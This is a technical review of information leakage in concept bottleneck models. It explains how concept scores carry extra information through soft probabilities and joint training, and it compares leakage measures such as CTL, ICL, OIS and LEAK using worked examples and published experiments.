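# Information-theoretic and adversarial penalties for removing leaked information from concept layers

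## How a concept layer carries information it should not

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first predicts a list of attributes, called concepts, that people have named in advance, and then computes its answer only from those predictions. The units that hold the predictions form the concept layer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older idea under this name. A radiologist or a birdwatcher can look at the concept layer to see what an answer is based on, and can correct a wrong prediction and see how the answer changes.

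Both uses assume that the unit for "black wings" holds only information about black wings. Often it holds other information too, which the second half of the network uses. Researchers call this extra information "leakage" and have proposed various training penalties to reduce it. Whether a penalty can work depends on how the extra information gets into the layer and what the penalty measures.

### A bird classifier with named attributes

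One of the two data sets that Koh and colleagues used is Caltech-UCSD Birds, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Their concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing colour and beak shape. The original annotations were noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows are annotated as having black wings, for example, every crow gets the label "black wings". The result of the vote is the concept label, C, and the species is the task label, Y.

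The encoder is an image network that turns a photograph X into 112 numbers, the concept scores Ĉ. The label predictor uses only these scores to predict the species. For the birds, it is a single linear layer with one weight per attribute for each species, so a person can look up which attributes count towards "crow".

A concept score starts as a logit, an unbounded real number, which a sigmoid function converts to a probability between 0 and 1. A model with soft concepts gives the label predictor the logit or the probability unchanged, while a model with hard concepts first rounds the score to 0 or 1. Scores of 0.93 and 0.97 for black wings both indicate that the wings are black, and a hard model rounds both to 1, but a soft model passes the difference between them to the label predictor.

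Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent training fits the encoder to the concept labels and, separately, fits the label predictor to the true concept labels. The two parts only meet at test time.
- Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the label predictor to the scores that the encoder actually produces.
- Joint training fits both at once. It minimises the task loss plus λ times the sum of the concept losses, where λ sets how much a wrong concept counts against a wrong species.

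A very large λ makes joint training similar to sequential training, and λ = 0 gives an ordinary network with no concepts. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for the bird photographs. The joint model got the species wrong on 19.9% of test photographs, compared with 24.3% for the sequential model, 24.0% for the independent model and 17.5% for an ordinary network. The share of wrong concepts barely differed, at 3.1% for the joint model and 3.4% for the sequential and independent models. This weakly suggests that the joint model's scores carried something besides better concept predictions.

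Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, got a much clearer signal by shrinking the concept layer to a single unit. They used knee X-rays, where the task is to grade arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 and radiologists have annotated ten clinical concepts. For each concept, they trained a CBM with that concept alone and compared it with an "oracle" that predicts the grade from the concept's true value. The oracle's root-mean-square error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 depending on the concept. The joint CBM's ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 it reached with all ten concepts, so the single unit must have carried information beyond its own concept. The errors of the independent and sequential models stayed close to the oracle's.

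This made it seem that joint training caused the leakage, and that an encoder trained without task labels would have nothing to leak.

### Odd or even, from concepts that never occur

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that a concept layer can leak information. Their model had to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, leaving equal numbers of odd and even digits, so both concept labels were 0 for every image. A classifier that works from those labels can only guess, and should be right 50% of the time.

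The model was trained sequentially. An encoder with two hidden layers of 128 units first learned to predict the two concepts, with no access to parity. The encoder was then frozen, and a second network of the same shape learned to predict parity from the two concept probabilities. It was correct on 69% of the test images.

Concept scores can leak information because a classifier's probability depends on how far an input lies from the decision boundary. An image that is clearly not a 4 and one that is slightly 4-like get different scores, even if both round to 0. Mahinpei and colleagues compared the scores with the first principal component of the images, the direction along which the data vary most. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with it, and the score for "is a 5" had one of −0.67. That direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. The encoder had therefore preserved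 approximate information about a useful direction in the data, although it was not trained to do so.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the experiment with 3 and 4 as the two concepts, and they reran it in that form. They used an encoder with one hidden layer and a nearest-neighbour label predictor, which needs no training and so cannot fail to converge. They also ran a version that keeps the 3s and 4s in the data. In that version, the concepts can legitimately give about 60% accuracy on parity, because they determine the parity of the 3s and 4s, which are about a fifth of the images, and guessing is right half the time on the rest.

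| Images | Soft scores | Hard scores | Available from the concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s and 4s removed | 67.3% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 3s and 4s kept | 64.2% | 59.6% | about 60% |

Rounding brings accuracy down to almost exactly what the labels allow. The soft scores beat it in both rows.

### Why gradient descent leaks

Two mechanisms are at work here, and a penalty may deal with one and miss the other.

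The parity result requires only the first. Fitting a concept determines which side of a boundary each input falls on, but does little to constrain where on that side it falls. Lockhart and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters of points in a plane, arranged so that the concept label gives no information about the task label. A soft concept score still gave 85.6% accuracy on the task, against 49.5% for a hard one, because the clusters stayed separate when the points were mapped onto a line. No gradient from the task reached the encoder, so the label predictor was using structure that was already there.

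Joint training adds the second mechanism, because the encoder can adjust its scores to suit the task. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the concept labels cannot separate them. But the encoder can score fur slightly higher than tail for cats and tail slightly higher than fur for dogs, and the label predictor can then tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores.

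Training ends up there because a small distortion in a concept score can raise the concept loss by much less than it lowers the task loss. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Lowering a correct "fur" score from 0.98 to 0.97 raises the concept loss by about 0.01, while raising the probability of the right label, cat or dog, from 0.5 to 1 lowers the task loss by 0.69. Gradient descent minimizes the sum of the two losses, with the concept loss multiplied by λ. In the bird experiments λ was 0.01, which reduces the distortion's contribution to the sum to about 0.0001.

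Leakage can improve accuracy, however, only if the concepts do not fully determine the task label. Havasi and colleagues identify this as a main cause of leakage. When the input contains information about the label that the concept labels miss, a model that uses only the concepts must lose accuracy, and a soft model can recover it by leaking. Mahinpei and colleagues built a small artificial example in which the label depends on three independent yes-or-no concepts, and left one of them out. A network given the true values of the other two reached an AUC of 0.875 (AUC is a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A joint CBM with only those two units reached 0.999. Each unit on its own predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where a unit without leakage would have scored 0.5.

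A complete concept set reduces the pressure on units to carry information about other concepts, but it doesn't ensure that each unit encodes only its own. When Mahinpei and colleagues restored the third concept, the units' spare precision still carried extra information, and each unit predicted the other two concepts with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67.

Complete concept sets are also rare in practice. The most recent statement of the problem, Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), starts from this fact and defends leakage. He cut the bird concepts down to 22, and an independently trained CBM identified the species 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 extra, unlabelled units next to the 22 concepts reached 73.3%, with nearly the same concept accuracy. He argues that such leakage is benign if it is in a part of the representation that does not change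 when someone corrects a concept. A model with 500 unlabelled units may not explain much, but when the concepts are incomplete, any penalty that fully removes the leak also removes the accuracy that came from it.

### Hard concepts leak less, but they leak

Researchers disagree about whether rounding away the extra precision in concept values stops leakage. Havasi and colleagues hold that hard CBMs avoid leakage, and Lockhart and colleagues say that rounding prevents it completely. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even hard concepts can leak. They took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and created meaningless concepts by dividing the space of images with random planes. Each concept recorded which side of a plane an image fell on. One hard random concept predicted parity with 55.8% accuracy, and a hundred predicted it with 78.3%. The soft versions reached 59.2% and 92.4%.

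Some of that 78.3% is not leakage under the definition used here, since the true labels of a hundred random planes already locate an image fairly well. But a hard score can still leak through its mistakes. If the encoder wrongly marks black wings more often on ravens than on jays, the errors carry information about the species. A unit that is wrong 3.4% of the time, the average for the independent and sequential bird models, can carry at most 0.21 bits beyond its concept label. Over 112 units, that limit adds up to 24 bits, and identifying one of 200 species takes fewer than 8. Real errors surely carry far less, but rounding alone does not rule out leakage.

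The disagreement is partly about the label predictor. In the hard CBMs that Havasi and colleagues describe, the predictor is trained on true concept labels, so it never learns to interpret the encoder's mistakes. The layer may therefore contain information that the predictor has not learned to use.

### Counting leakage in bits

To penalise leakage one needs a number for it, and the numbers in this literature come from information theory. The entropy of a quantity Y measures how uncertain it is:

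H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits. H(Y|C) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once C is known. The mutual information between two quantities is the drop in uncertainty, and conditional mutual information is the further drop when something else is known already:

I(Y;C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C)

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

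In a hypothetical dataset, crows, ravens, cardinals and blue jays are equally common, and the only concept is "black wings", which is true of crows and ravens. The encoder gives every crow 0.99 and every raven 0.97. It gives both cardinals and blue jays 0.02 against sky and 0.04 against leaves, and each background occurs half the time. Rounded to 0 or 1, the score is correct for every bird.

The species has 2 bits of entropy. The concept label halves the candidates, so I(Y;C) = 1 bit and H(Y|C) = 1 bit. The score separates crows from ravens exactly but does not separate cardinals from jays, so 1 bit remains half of the time, which gives H(Y|Ĉ) = 0.5 bits and I(Y;Ĉ) = 1.5 bits. The score already determines the concept label, so H(Y|Ĉ,C) is also 0.5 bits, and the leak about the species is I(Y;Ĉ|C) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. The difference between sky and leaves is also a leak, but it carries no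 information about the species.

The parity experiment allows the same kind of calculation on real data. The concept labels there are all 0 and carry no information, so any information the scores carry about parity has leaked. Without the scores, the uncertainty about parity is 1 bit. Predicting parity from the scores with 69% accuracy leaves at most 0.893 bits of uncertainty, the entropy of a coin that lands heads 69% of the time. The two scores therefore carry at least 0.107 bits of information about parity.

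### Four quantities a penalty might reduce

The four quantities that a designer might try to reduce each have a different value in the bird example. Ĉⱼ is the score for one concept, and Cⱼ is its label.

| Quantity | What it counts | Score above | Pure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(X;Ĉ) | everything the scores keep of the photograph | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| I(Y;Ĉ) | everything the scores tell about the species | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
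| I(Y;Ĉ\|C) | what they tell about the species beyond the concept labels | 0.5 bits | 0 |
| I(Ĉⱼ;X\|Cⱼ) | what one score keeps of the photograph beyond its own label | 1 bit | 0 |

Penalizing I(X;Ĉ) or I(Y;Ĉ) removes legitimate information along with the leak. Because the scores depend only on the photograph, I(X;Ĉ) = I(C;Ĉ) + I(X;Ĉ|C), where the first term is concept information and the second is surplus. A penalty on the total pushes both terms toward zero, where the scores are constants. Only the concept loss counteracts this for the first term, so what survives depends on the penalty weight, and nothing in the penalty makes the surplus go first. Penalizing I(Y;Ĉ) has the same defect, and the effect is worse because it targets information about the species. A concept such as black wings is in the model to provide that information.

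Conditioning on the concept labels avoids this. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) both define leakage as I(Y;Ĉ|C). Perfect concept scores have no leakage under this definition, so a penalty can in principle reduce leakage to zero without affecting the concepts.

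I(Y;Ĉ|C) misses the sky-and-leaves signal, because the background does not help predict the species. It also misses mixing between concepts. If the wing-colour unit also holds the beak shape, conditioning on all the concept labels at once hides this. The measure also can never exceed I(Y;X|C), the information the photograph carries about the species beyond the concept labels. When the concepts determine the task label, that limit is zero, so the measure is zero whatever the scores contain. In the three-concept model of Mahinpei and colleagues, the label followed exactly from the concepts, so I(Y;Ĉ|C) was zero even though the units were impure.

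The fourth quantity, I(Ĉⱼ;X|Cⱼ), closes those gaps. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) observe that ordinary training requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information, even the entire photograph. They therefore minimise this quantity for each concept separately. It is zero only if the photograph affects the score through that concept's label alone.

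A penalty on I(Ĉⱼ;X|Cⱼ) allows a prediction to carry the information in the concept label but penalizes any other information about the input, including uncertainty. For example, a score of 0.6 for black wings on a blurred photograph reflects real uncertainty, which is information about the photograph that the label does not contain. Lockhart and colleagues built a data set in which uncertainty about the concept is the main clue to the task label. Plain rounded predictions gave 51.9% accuracy, while averaging many rounded predictions, each made with a random part of the encoder switched off, preserved the uncertainty and gave 95.2%. Whether this uncertainty belongs to the concept or to the leak depends on the definition, and the four quantities differ in whether they count it as leakage.

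### Why the encoder needs noise

The values of I(X;Ĉ) and I(Ĉⱼ;X|Cⱼ) are also useless for an ordinary encoder, which is deterministic and so always gives the same photograph the same score. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A score written to three decimals then carries about 10 bits of information about the photograph, and one written to six decimals carries about 20. Every further digit adds more, so the mutual information is infinite if the score is an exact real number.

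Computing the mutual information by counting over a finite data set does not help. If a unit gives all 11,788 bird photographs different scores, its score identifies the photograph, and the mutual information is log₂ 11,788, or 13.5 bits, whether or not the unit leaks badly. Small changes to the encoder's weights don't change this value unless two photographs get exactly the same score, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

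Random noise on the score repairs this. If the scores vary across photographs with standard deviation s, the noise has standard deviation σ, and both follow a bell curve, the mutual information is

I(X;Ĉ) = ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²)

The quantity is half a bit when s equals σ and 3.3 bits when s is ten times σ. It is now finite, and it falls when the encoder pulls its scores closer together, so a penalty can reduce it. Almudévar and colleagues therefore treat the standard CBM as an encoder with zero noise and give their own encoder Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.

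The two quantities that involve the species stay finite without noise because they cannot exceed the entropy of the species, which is at most 7.6 bits for 200 species. But they do not depend on the size of a signal. In the four-bird example, the encoder could give crows 0.990001 and ravens 0.990000, and I(Y;Ĉ|C) would still be half a bit, although a classifier trained to find the leak could easily miss such a small difference. Noise masks the difference only if it is added to the score that the label predictor receives. If the noise appears only in the penalty's formula, the difference remains in the score.

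## How leakage is measured, and what each measure misses

The definitions of leakage depend on unknown probabilities, such as the chance that a bird is a crow given its exact concept scores. Researchers estimate these probabilities from a limited number of images, usually by training a small classifier on the scores and checking what it can predict. Measures differ in what the classifier predicts, what its results are compared with, and what kind of classifier it is. As a result, a model can score close to zero on one measure and show heavy leakage on another.

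### Estimating a conditional leak with two probes

The leak I(Y;Ĉ|C) is the difference between two uncertainties, H(Y|C) and H(Y|Ĉ,C). Makonnen and colleagues estimate each of them with a classifier, or probe. A labels-only probe predicts the task label from the true concept labels, and a full probe predicts it from the concept labels and the scores together. On examples held out from training, each probe has a cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer. The estimate is one cross-entropy minus the other:

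estimated leak = cross-entropy(labels only) − cross-entropy(labels and scores)

Most software reports cross-entropy in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

The four-bird data set from the previous section has a known leak of 0.5 bits, because the score separates crows (0.99) from ravens (0.97) but not cardinals from jays. The labels-only probe can do no better than give each of the two remaining species a probability of 0.5, which costs 1 bit per bird. What the full probe costs depends on how well it has learned to use the score:

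| Full probe | Crows and ravens | Cardinals and jays | Average | Estimated leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the score perfectly | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Gives the right black bird 0.9 | 0.15 bits | 1 bit | 0.58 bits | 0.42 bits |
| Cannot tell 0.99 from 0.97 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Same, and guesses from the background | 1 bit | 1.32 bits | 1.16 bits | −0.16 bits |

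The probe in the last row had a small training set in which jays happened to appear among leaves more often than cardinals did. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to whichever species it associates with the background, but it is right only half the time. This makes the leakage estimate negative, which is impossible for true leakage.

With enough test data, a probe's cross-entropy cannot fall below the true uncertainty. It exceeds it by an amount that depends on how far the probe's probabilities are from the correct ones. The estimate is therefore

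estimated leak = true leak + excess of the labels-only probe − excess of the full probe

A poor full probe makes leakage look smaller than it is, while a poor labels-only probe makes it look larger, because information already in the concept labels is then counted as leakage.

Makonnen and colleagues tested the estimate on artificial data in which they controlled the leak. Each example has 500 or 2,500 random features. A random mixture of the first b features sets the probability of each concept. A mixture of the remaining features affects only the scores and the task label, so it is leakage by construction. A larger b leaves fewer features for the leak, so a working measure should fall as b rises. They tried 30 values of b, with five runs each, across 24 settings that differed in the number of examples (500 to 10,000), the number of concepts (50 or 200), the number of features and the noise.

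The estimate fell in nearly all settings, but its behavior depended heavily on the choice of probe. XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, gave the steadiest decline and rarely a negative value. A neural network with one hidden layer became erratic when there was a lot of noise. Random forests, which average many separate trees, often gave negative estimates and hardly responded to the leak in noisy settings. These problems remained despite temperature scaling, which rescales each probe's confidence to match its accuracy. The experiment fixes the order of the leaks but not their size in bits, so it is better evidence that the estimate can rank models than that any particular value is accurate.

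Ragkousis and Parbhoo estimate the same quantity with a decision tree, which also shows where the leak is. They first fit a tree to the true concept labels. They then split each leaf further using the soft scores, keeping the same minimum number of examples per leaf so that any new split can only come from the scores' extra precision. The drop in entropy from a split is the leak at that leaf. In the four-bird data, the black-winged leaf holds crows and ravens, and splitting at a score of 0.98 separates them and reduces entropy by 1 bit. No split reduces entropy in the other leaf. Each leaf holds half of the birds, so the average leak is 0.5 bits, which is the correct value.

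### CTL and ICL: one score against one label

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, avoid conditioning and compare two totals. Their concepts-task leakage (CTL) for concept j is

CTLⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉⱼ;Y) − I(Cⱼ;Y)) / H(Y)

and a model's CTL is the average over its concepts. In the four-bird data the score has 1.5 bits of information about the species, the label has 1 bit and the species has 2 bits of entropy, so CTL is 0.25. A CTL of zero means that no single score is more informative about the task label than its own concept label is.

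Interconcept leakage (ICL) makes the same comparison between two concepts i and j, and a model's ICL is the average over pairs:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ)·H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)·H(Cⱼ)))

ICL is zero if no two scores share more information than their labels do. The entropy of a real-valued score depends on how precisely one measures it, so ICL requires a convention for that precision, which CTL doesn't need.

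Parisini and colleagues estimate these quantities without training a classifier, using the Kraskov-Stögbauer-Grassberger method. For each image, the method finds the distance to the third-nearest neighbour based on the score and task label together, then counts how many images lie within that distance based on the score alone and on the label alone. Small counts indicate a strong dependence between the score and the label.

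Because CTL compares totals, it can be zero when a score has lost some information about its concept and gained an equal amount of leaked information. Suppose the "black wings" unit gives 1 for crows and cardinals and 0 for ravens and jays. It then has 1 bit of information about the species, the same as the true label, so CTL is zero. But the conditional leak is 1 bit, since the label and the score together identify the species. This case is easy to notice in practice because the unit is right about wing colour only half the time. Smaller errors that offset leakage are harder to notice. A unit that is wrong at random 3.4% of the time loses 0.21 bits about the species, and could leak that much before CTL rose above zero.

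CTL can detect leakage even where the concept labels fully determine the task label and the conditional measure is therefore always zero. Parisini and colleagues built three such tasks, each with a task label that was a non-linear function of the concepts, and gave their models a linear label predictor. Even with the true concept labels, a linear predictor was only 69%, 81% and 86% accurate on these tasks. In joint training, the encoder can make up for this by storing the missing non-linear terms in the scores. In seven of nine comparisons, CTL and ICL together indicated more leakage than in the linear version of the same task.

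### How well CTL and ICL track a model's behaviour

To validate CTL and ICL, Parisini and colleagues looked for pairs of models with indistinguishable accuracy. On 3dshapes, a set of computer-drawn solids in coloured rooms, two soft CBMs with λ at 0.1 and 0.01 both had perfect concept and task accuracy. When they replaced all the predicted concept scores with true labels, one model's task accuracy did not change and the other's fell by 67 percentage points. CTL and ICL separated this pair and two others like it. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), varied too much between repeated evaluations to separate them.

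They then trained soft models and models that pass on raw logits, both at a range of λ values. They correlated each leakage score with the accuracy a model loses when true concept labels replace its concept scores. They could also vary the correlation between concepts in the synthetic data.

| Data set | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-concept table, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
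| Three-concept table, strongly correlated | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites (simple 2D shapes), uncorrelated | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, correlated | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, uncorrelated | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, correlated | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Bird photographs | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL does best overall. Its correlation with lost accuracy is statistically significant in all eight rows, against five for ICL and three for OIS. OIS is slightly ahead of ICL in three rows, so the conclusion of Parisini and colleagues that both of their scores systematically outperform OIS is right only for CTL. The correlations also fall when the concepts are correlated with one another, as they are in most real data. On the skin lesions, CTL's correlation is 0.49, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation in lost accuracy between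 models. Lost accuracy is also an imperfect measure of leakage, since Parisini and colleagues accept that a model can leak without losing accuracy.

Their other test was that a leakage score should be zero for hard CBMs, which they consider free of leakage by construction. CTL and ICL pass, but this is only limited evidence, because a hard score can leak through its mistakes and CTL is poorly suited to detecting that. In the bird data, all birds of a species have the same concept labels, so I(Cⱼ;Y) equals the label's whole entropy. A yes-or-no score that is yes about as often as the label has about the same entropy, so its CTL would be close to zero even if its mistakes leaked information.

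### OIS, NIS and URR: predicting something other than the answer

Espinosa Zarlenga and other colleagues proposed OIS in 2023 to test whether the unit for one concept also contains others. One trains a small neural network for each pair of concepts to predict concept j from score i, and enters its AUC in a matrix π(Ĉ,C). A second matrix, π(C,C), holds the AUCs one gets by predicting concept j from the true label of concept i. For k concepts,

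OIS = (2/k) · ‖π(Ĉ,C) − π(C,C)‖

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. OIS is zero if every score predicts every concept exactly as well as the matching label does.

Squaring removes the sign, so OIS also rises when a score predicts another concept worse than the score's own label does. Ordinary errors therefore count as impurity. This may partly explain why Parisini and colleagues found OIS well above zero for hard CBMs on every data set they tried, at levels similar to those of models that clearly leaked. OIS also takes a lot of computation, since 112 bird attributes need 12,432 networks, each of which adds some randomness from its own training. And because OIS does not use the task label, it does not change when a score reveals the species in a way that helps predict no other concept.

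Two papers that report OIS may be measuring different quantities. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) fill the matrices with importance scores from a model such as a random forest, and their formula sums the squared differences without taking the square root. For 112 concepts and a difference of 0.05 in every entry, the formula gives 0.1 with the root and 0.56 without it.

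The Niche Impurity Score (NIS) extends the idea to groups of units. For a concept j, one takes a group S of scores that leaves out concept j's own unit, trains a classifier ψ on them and computes

AUC(ψ(Ĉ_S), Cⱼ)

NIS averages this over concepts and groups. It can detect a concept spread so thinly over many units that no single unit would reveal it. A value of 0.5 means the other units carry no information about the concept, and 1 means they determine it. The formula doesn't compare this with the true labels, so if black wings and black tails usually occur together, NIS is high even for a perfectly pure model. Parisini and colleagues found it high for all their hard CBMs, and in their matched pairs it tended to be lower for the model that leaked more.

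The Uncertainty Reduction Ratio (URR) is about things that are not concepts, such as the background of a photograph. For a factor N of this kind,

URR = (H(N|C) − H(N|Ĉ,C)) / H(N|C)

As before, a pair of probes can estimate both entropies, but they predict N instead of Y. If all four birds appear equally often against sky and leaves, the background has 1 bit of uncertainty. The score reveals the background for cardinals and jays but not for crows and ravens, so half a bit remains and URR is 50%. I(Y;Ĉ|C) misses this leak. A URR of zero means that the scores add nothing about the annotated factors, but information about other factors may still have leaked.

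### LEAK: starting from the least relevant concepts

Debole and colleagues wanted to evaluate CBMs whose concept annotations come from models trained on images and text instead of from people. Their LEAK score starts from the observation that concepts with little relevance to the task should predict it badly. It works as follows:

- Sort the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the task label, with the weakest at the front.
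- For the first ℓ concepts, train two linear support vector machines (classifiers that separate classes with a flat boundary) to predict the task label, one from the scores and one from the true labels.
- Subtract their F1 scores, where F1 is a measure of accuracy that is 1 for a perfect classifier. The difference is gap(ℓ).
- Repeat for every ℓ from 1 to k, set negative gaps to zero, and average.

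LEAK = (1 / kZ) · Σ max(gap(ℓ), 0)

Z is 1 minus the average F1 from the true labels, which makes the maximum equal to 1. LEAK is zero if the scores do not beat the labels at any step.

An ordinary CBM had a LEAK of 0.18 on synthetic images of coloured shapes, 0.41 on celebrity faces (where the task is to predict gender) and 0.10 on the birds. Debole and colleagues traced most of the leak on the faces to the units for "big lips" and "bald", which is more useful for fixing a model than a single average would be.

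The bird results show a weakness in LEAK. A label-free CBM, which learns its concepts from an image-text model's similarity scores, had a LEAK of 0.01 on the birds and 0.53 on the faces. On the birds, its units matched the human annotations far less well than the ordinary CBM's did, yet it predicted the species almost as well, with an F1 of 0.68 against 0.69. Some of its information about the species must therefore have come from something other than the concepts named on its units. LEAK was still near zero because the true bird attributes identify the species almost perfectly. Even a badly contaminated layer can hardly predict the species better than they do, and LEAK counts a layer that does worse as zero.

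### What a low reading can mean

LEAK also depends on its probe being linear. Debole and colleagues note that if one concept is mixed into another in a non-linear way, a linear classifier may be unable to extract it, in which case the measured leakage is zero. Every other estimate has a version of this problem. Training a probe means searching a family of functions, such as flat boundaries, small networks or trees of a certain depth. High held-out accuracy shows that the information is there, but low accuracy may mean that the information is absent, that no function in the family can extract it, or that training failed to find one that does. Nearest-neighbour estimates don't use a trained probe, but they blur any structure finer than the distance between data points.

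The examples a probe trains on also matter. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, generated drawings of two fictional types of robot, which differ in body parts such as head, mouth and feet. The training images contained six of the ten foot shapes, and the test images contained all ten. The models they trained included a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number.

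They then tested whether the CEM's vectors for the unfamiliar robots revealed whether the feet were pointy or flat. A logistic regression trained on other unfamiliar robots was right at least 99% of the time. In a transfer test, a logistic regression trained on the familiar robots classified the unfamiliar ones correctly 30%, 48%, 58% and 90% of the time in four runs, where chance was 50%. Both tests used the same vectors and the same family of probes. Someone who had run only the transfer test might have concluded in two or three of the four runs that the vectors did not encode foot shape.

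A larger family of probes can detect more of the leak, but with limited data a very flexible full probe overfits, and its excess cross-entropy lowers the estimate of the leak, sometimes below zero. This probably happened with the random forests of Makonnen and colleagues. The best practical approach is to try several families and use the highest reliable estimate, which is still only a lower bound on the leaked information in the scores.

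### Two scores that leak only together

Some leaks are invisible to any measure that examines scores one at a time, however good its probes are. Suppose that crows and ravens are equally common and both have black wings and a strong beak, so the two concept labels are always 1 and say nothing about which bird it is. The encoder gives each score a value of 0.97 or 0.98, and the four combinations are equally common:

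| "Black wings" score | "Strong beak" score | Species |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.97 | crow |
| 0.97 | 0.98 | raven |
| 0.98 | 0.97 | raven |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | crow |

A wing score of 0.97 occurs equally often in crows and in ravens, and so does a score of 0.98. Knowing the wing score therefore leaves the full bit of uncertainty about the species, so I(Y;Ĉ₁) = 0. The same is true of the beak score, so I(Y;Ĉ₂) = 0. But the two scores together determine the species, because the bird is a crow if they match and a raven if they differ, a pattern computer scientists call parity. So I(Y;Ĉ₁,Ĉ₂) = 1 bit, and since the concept labels are constant, all of it is leakage.

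CTL averages the single-score terms, which are all zero here. ICL is also zero, because the wing score carries no information about the beak score. LEAK uses both scores in its last step, but a linear support vector machine trained on these four cases has all its weights at zero, and a decision tree that picks the best next split gains nothing from either score. Only a joint estimate with a sufficiently flexible probe, such as the two-probe method with a small neural network, would find the missing bit. Checking pairs of scores does not solve the problem in general, since a parity over three scores cannot be detected from any two of them, nor a parity over ten from any nine.

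A linear label predictor can't use a parity signal, so training with one does little to push the encoder to create that signal. A label predictor with hidden layers can use it, and Parisini and colleagues used one with two hidden layers of 64 units for all the image data sets.

Scores can also leak in combination in a more ordinary way, which a linear predictor can use. In the cat-and-dog classifier of Havasi and colleagues, the signal is the small difference between the fur and tail scores. If blur or lighting shifts both scores together by much more than that difference, a predictor can identify the animal by subtracting one score from the other, even though each score alone is almost uninformative. CTL would be low in this case. ICL would rise because the two scores move together, but it would not show that the leaked information distinguishes cats from dogs.

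Parisini and colleagues point out that estimates of mutual information are biased and that the bias depends on the number of dimensions, which complicates the natural approach of estimating I(Ĉ;Y) for the whole concept layer at once. For CEMs, they therefore no longer subtract a value for the one-dimensional label from a value for a 16-dimensional vector. They compare the vectors only between models, so they lose the reference point that makes a zero meaningful.

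### A near-zero score from a model that bypasses its concepts

A measure also has to cover the values that the label predictor uses. A CEM represents each concept with both a probability, which people see, and a vector, from which the model computes its answer. When Parisini and colleagues increased the weight on the concept loss, CTL and ICL for the probabilities fell, as in an ordinary CBM, but the vectors became more informative about other concepts. Measuring only the probabilities would have missed this increase.

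Skirzyński and colleagues give a more extreme case. They computed CTL and ICL on the robot drawings for four architectures: a CBM, a CEM, a probabilistic CBM (which represents each concept by a bell-shaped distribution), and an energy-based CBM (which learns to score how well an image, a set of concepts and an answer fit together).

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
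| Probabilistic CBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

These figures come from a single training run, so the order of the other three models is uncertain. Skirzyński and colleagues explain the energy-based model's result by noting that it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts. An encoder turns the drawing into a list of numbers, and separate parts of the model use that list to predict the concepts and the type of robot. The concepts affect the answer only once somebody corrects one of them. Because information about the answer can bypass the concept scores, it doesn't need to be encoded in them, so the model with the widest side channel of the four has the lowest leakage.

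The CBM in the table has the opposite problem. Its label predictor is a logistic regression trained on true concept labels, so it never learned to use any extra information in the scores. When Skirzyński and colleagues rounded this model's scores, its accuracy did not change. Yet its CTL is about thirty times that of the energy-based model, because CTL measures the information in the scores whether or not the label predictor uses it.

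## Limiting what the scores keep of the input: Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models

The simplest quantity to penalise is I(X;Ĉ), all the information the scores keep about the photograph, although this includes legitimate concept information as well as the leak. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) bases a training objective on it. They report less leakage in every model they tested and often better accuracy. But they derive two losses from that objective, and one of them no longer contains I(X;Ĉ).

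### An objective with three terms

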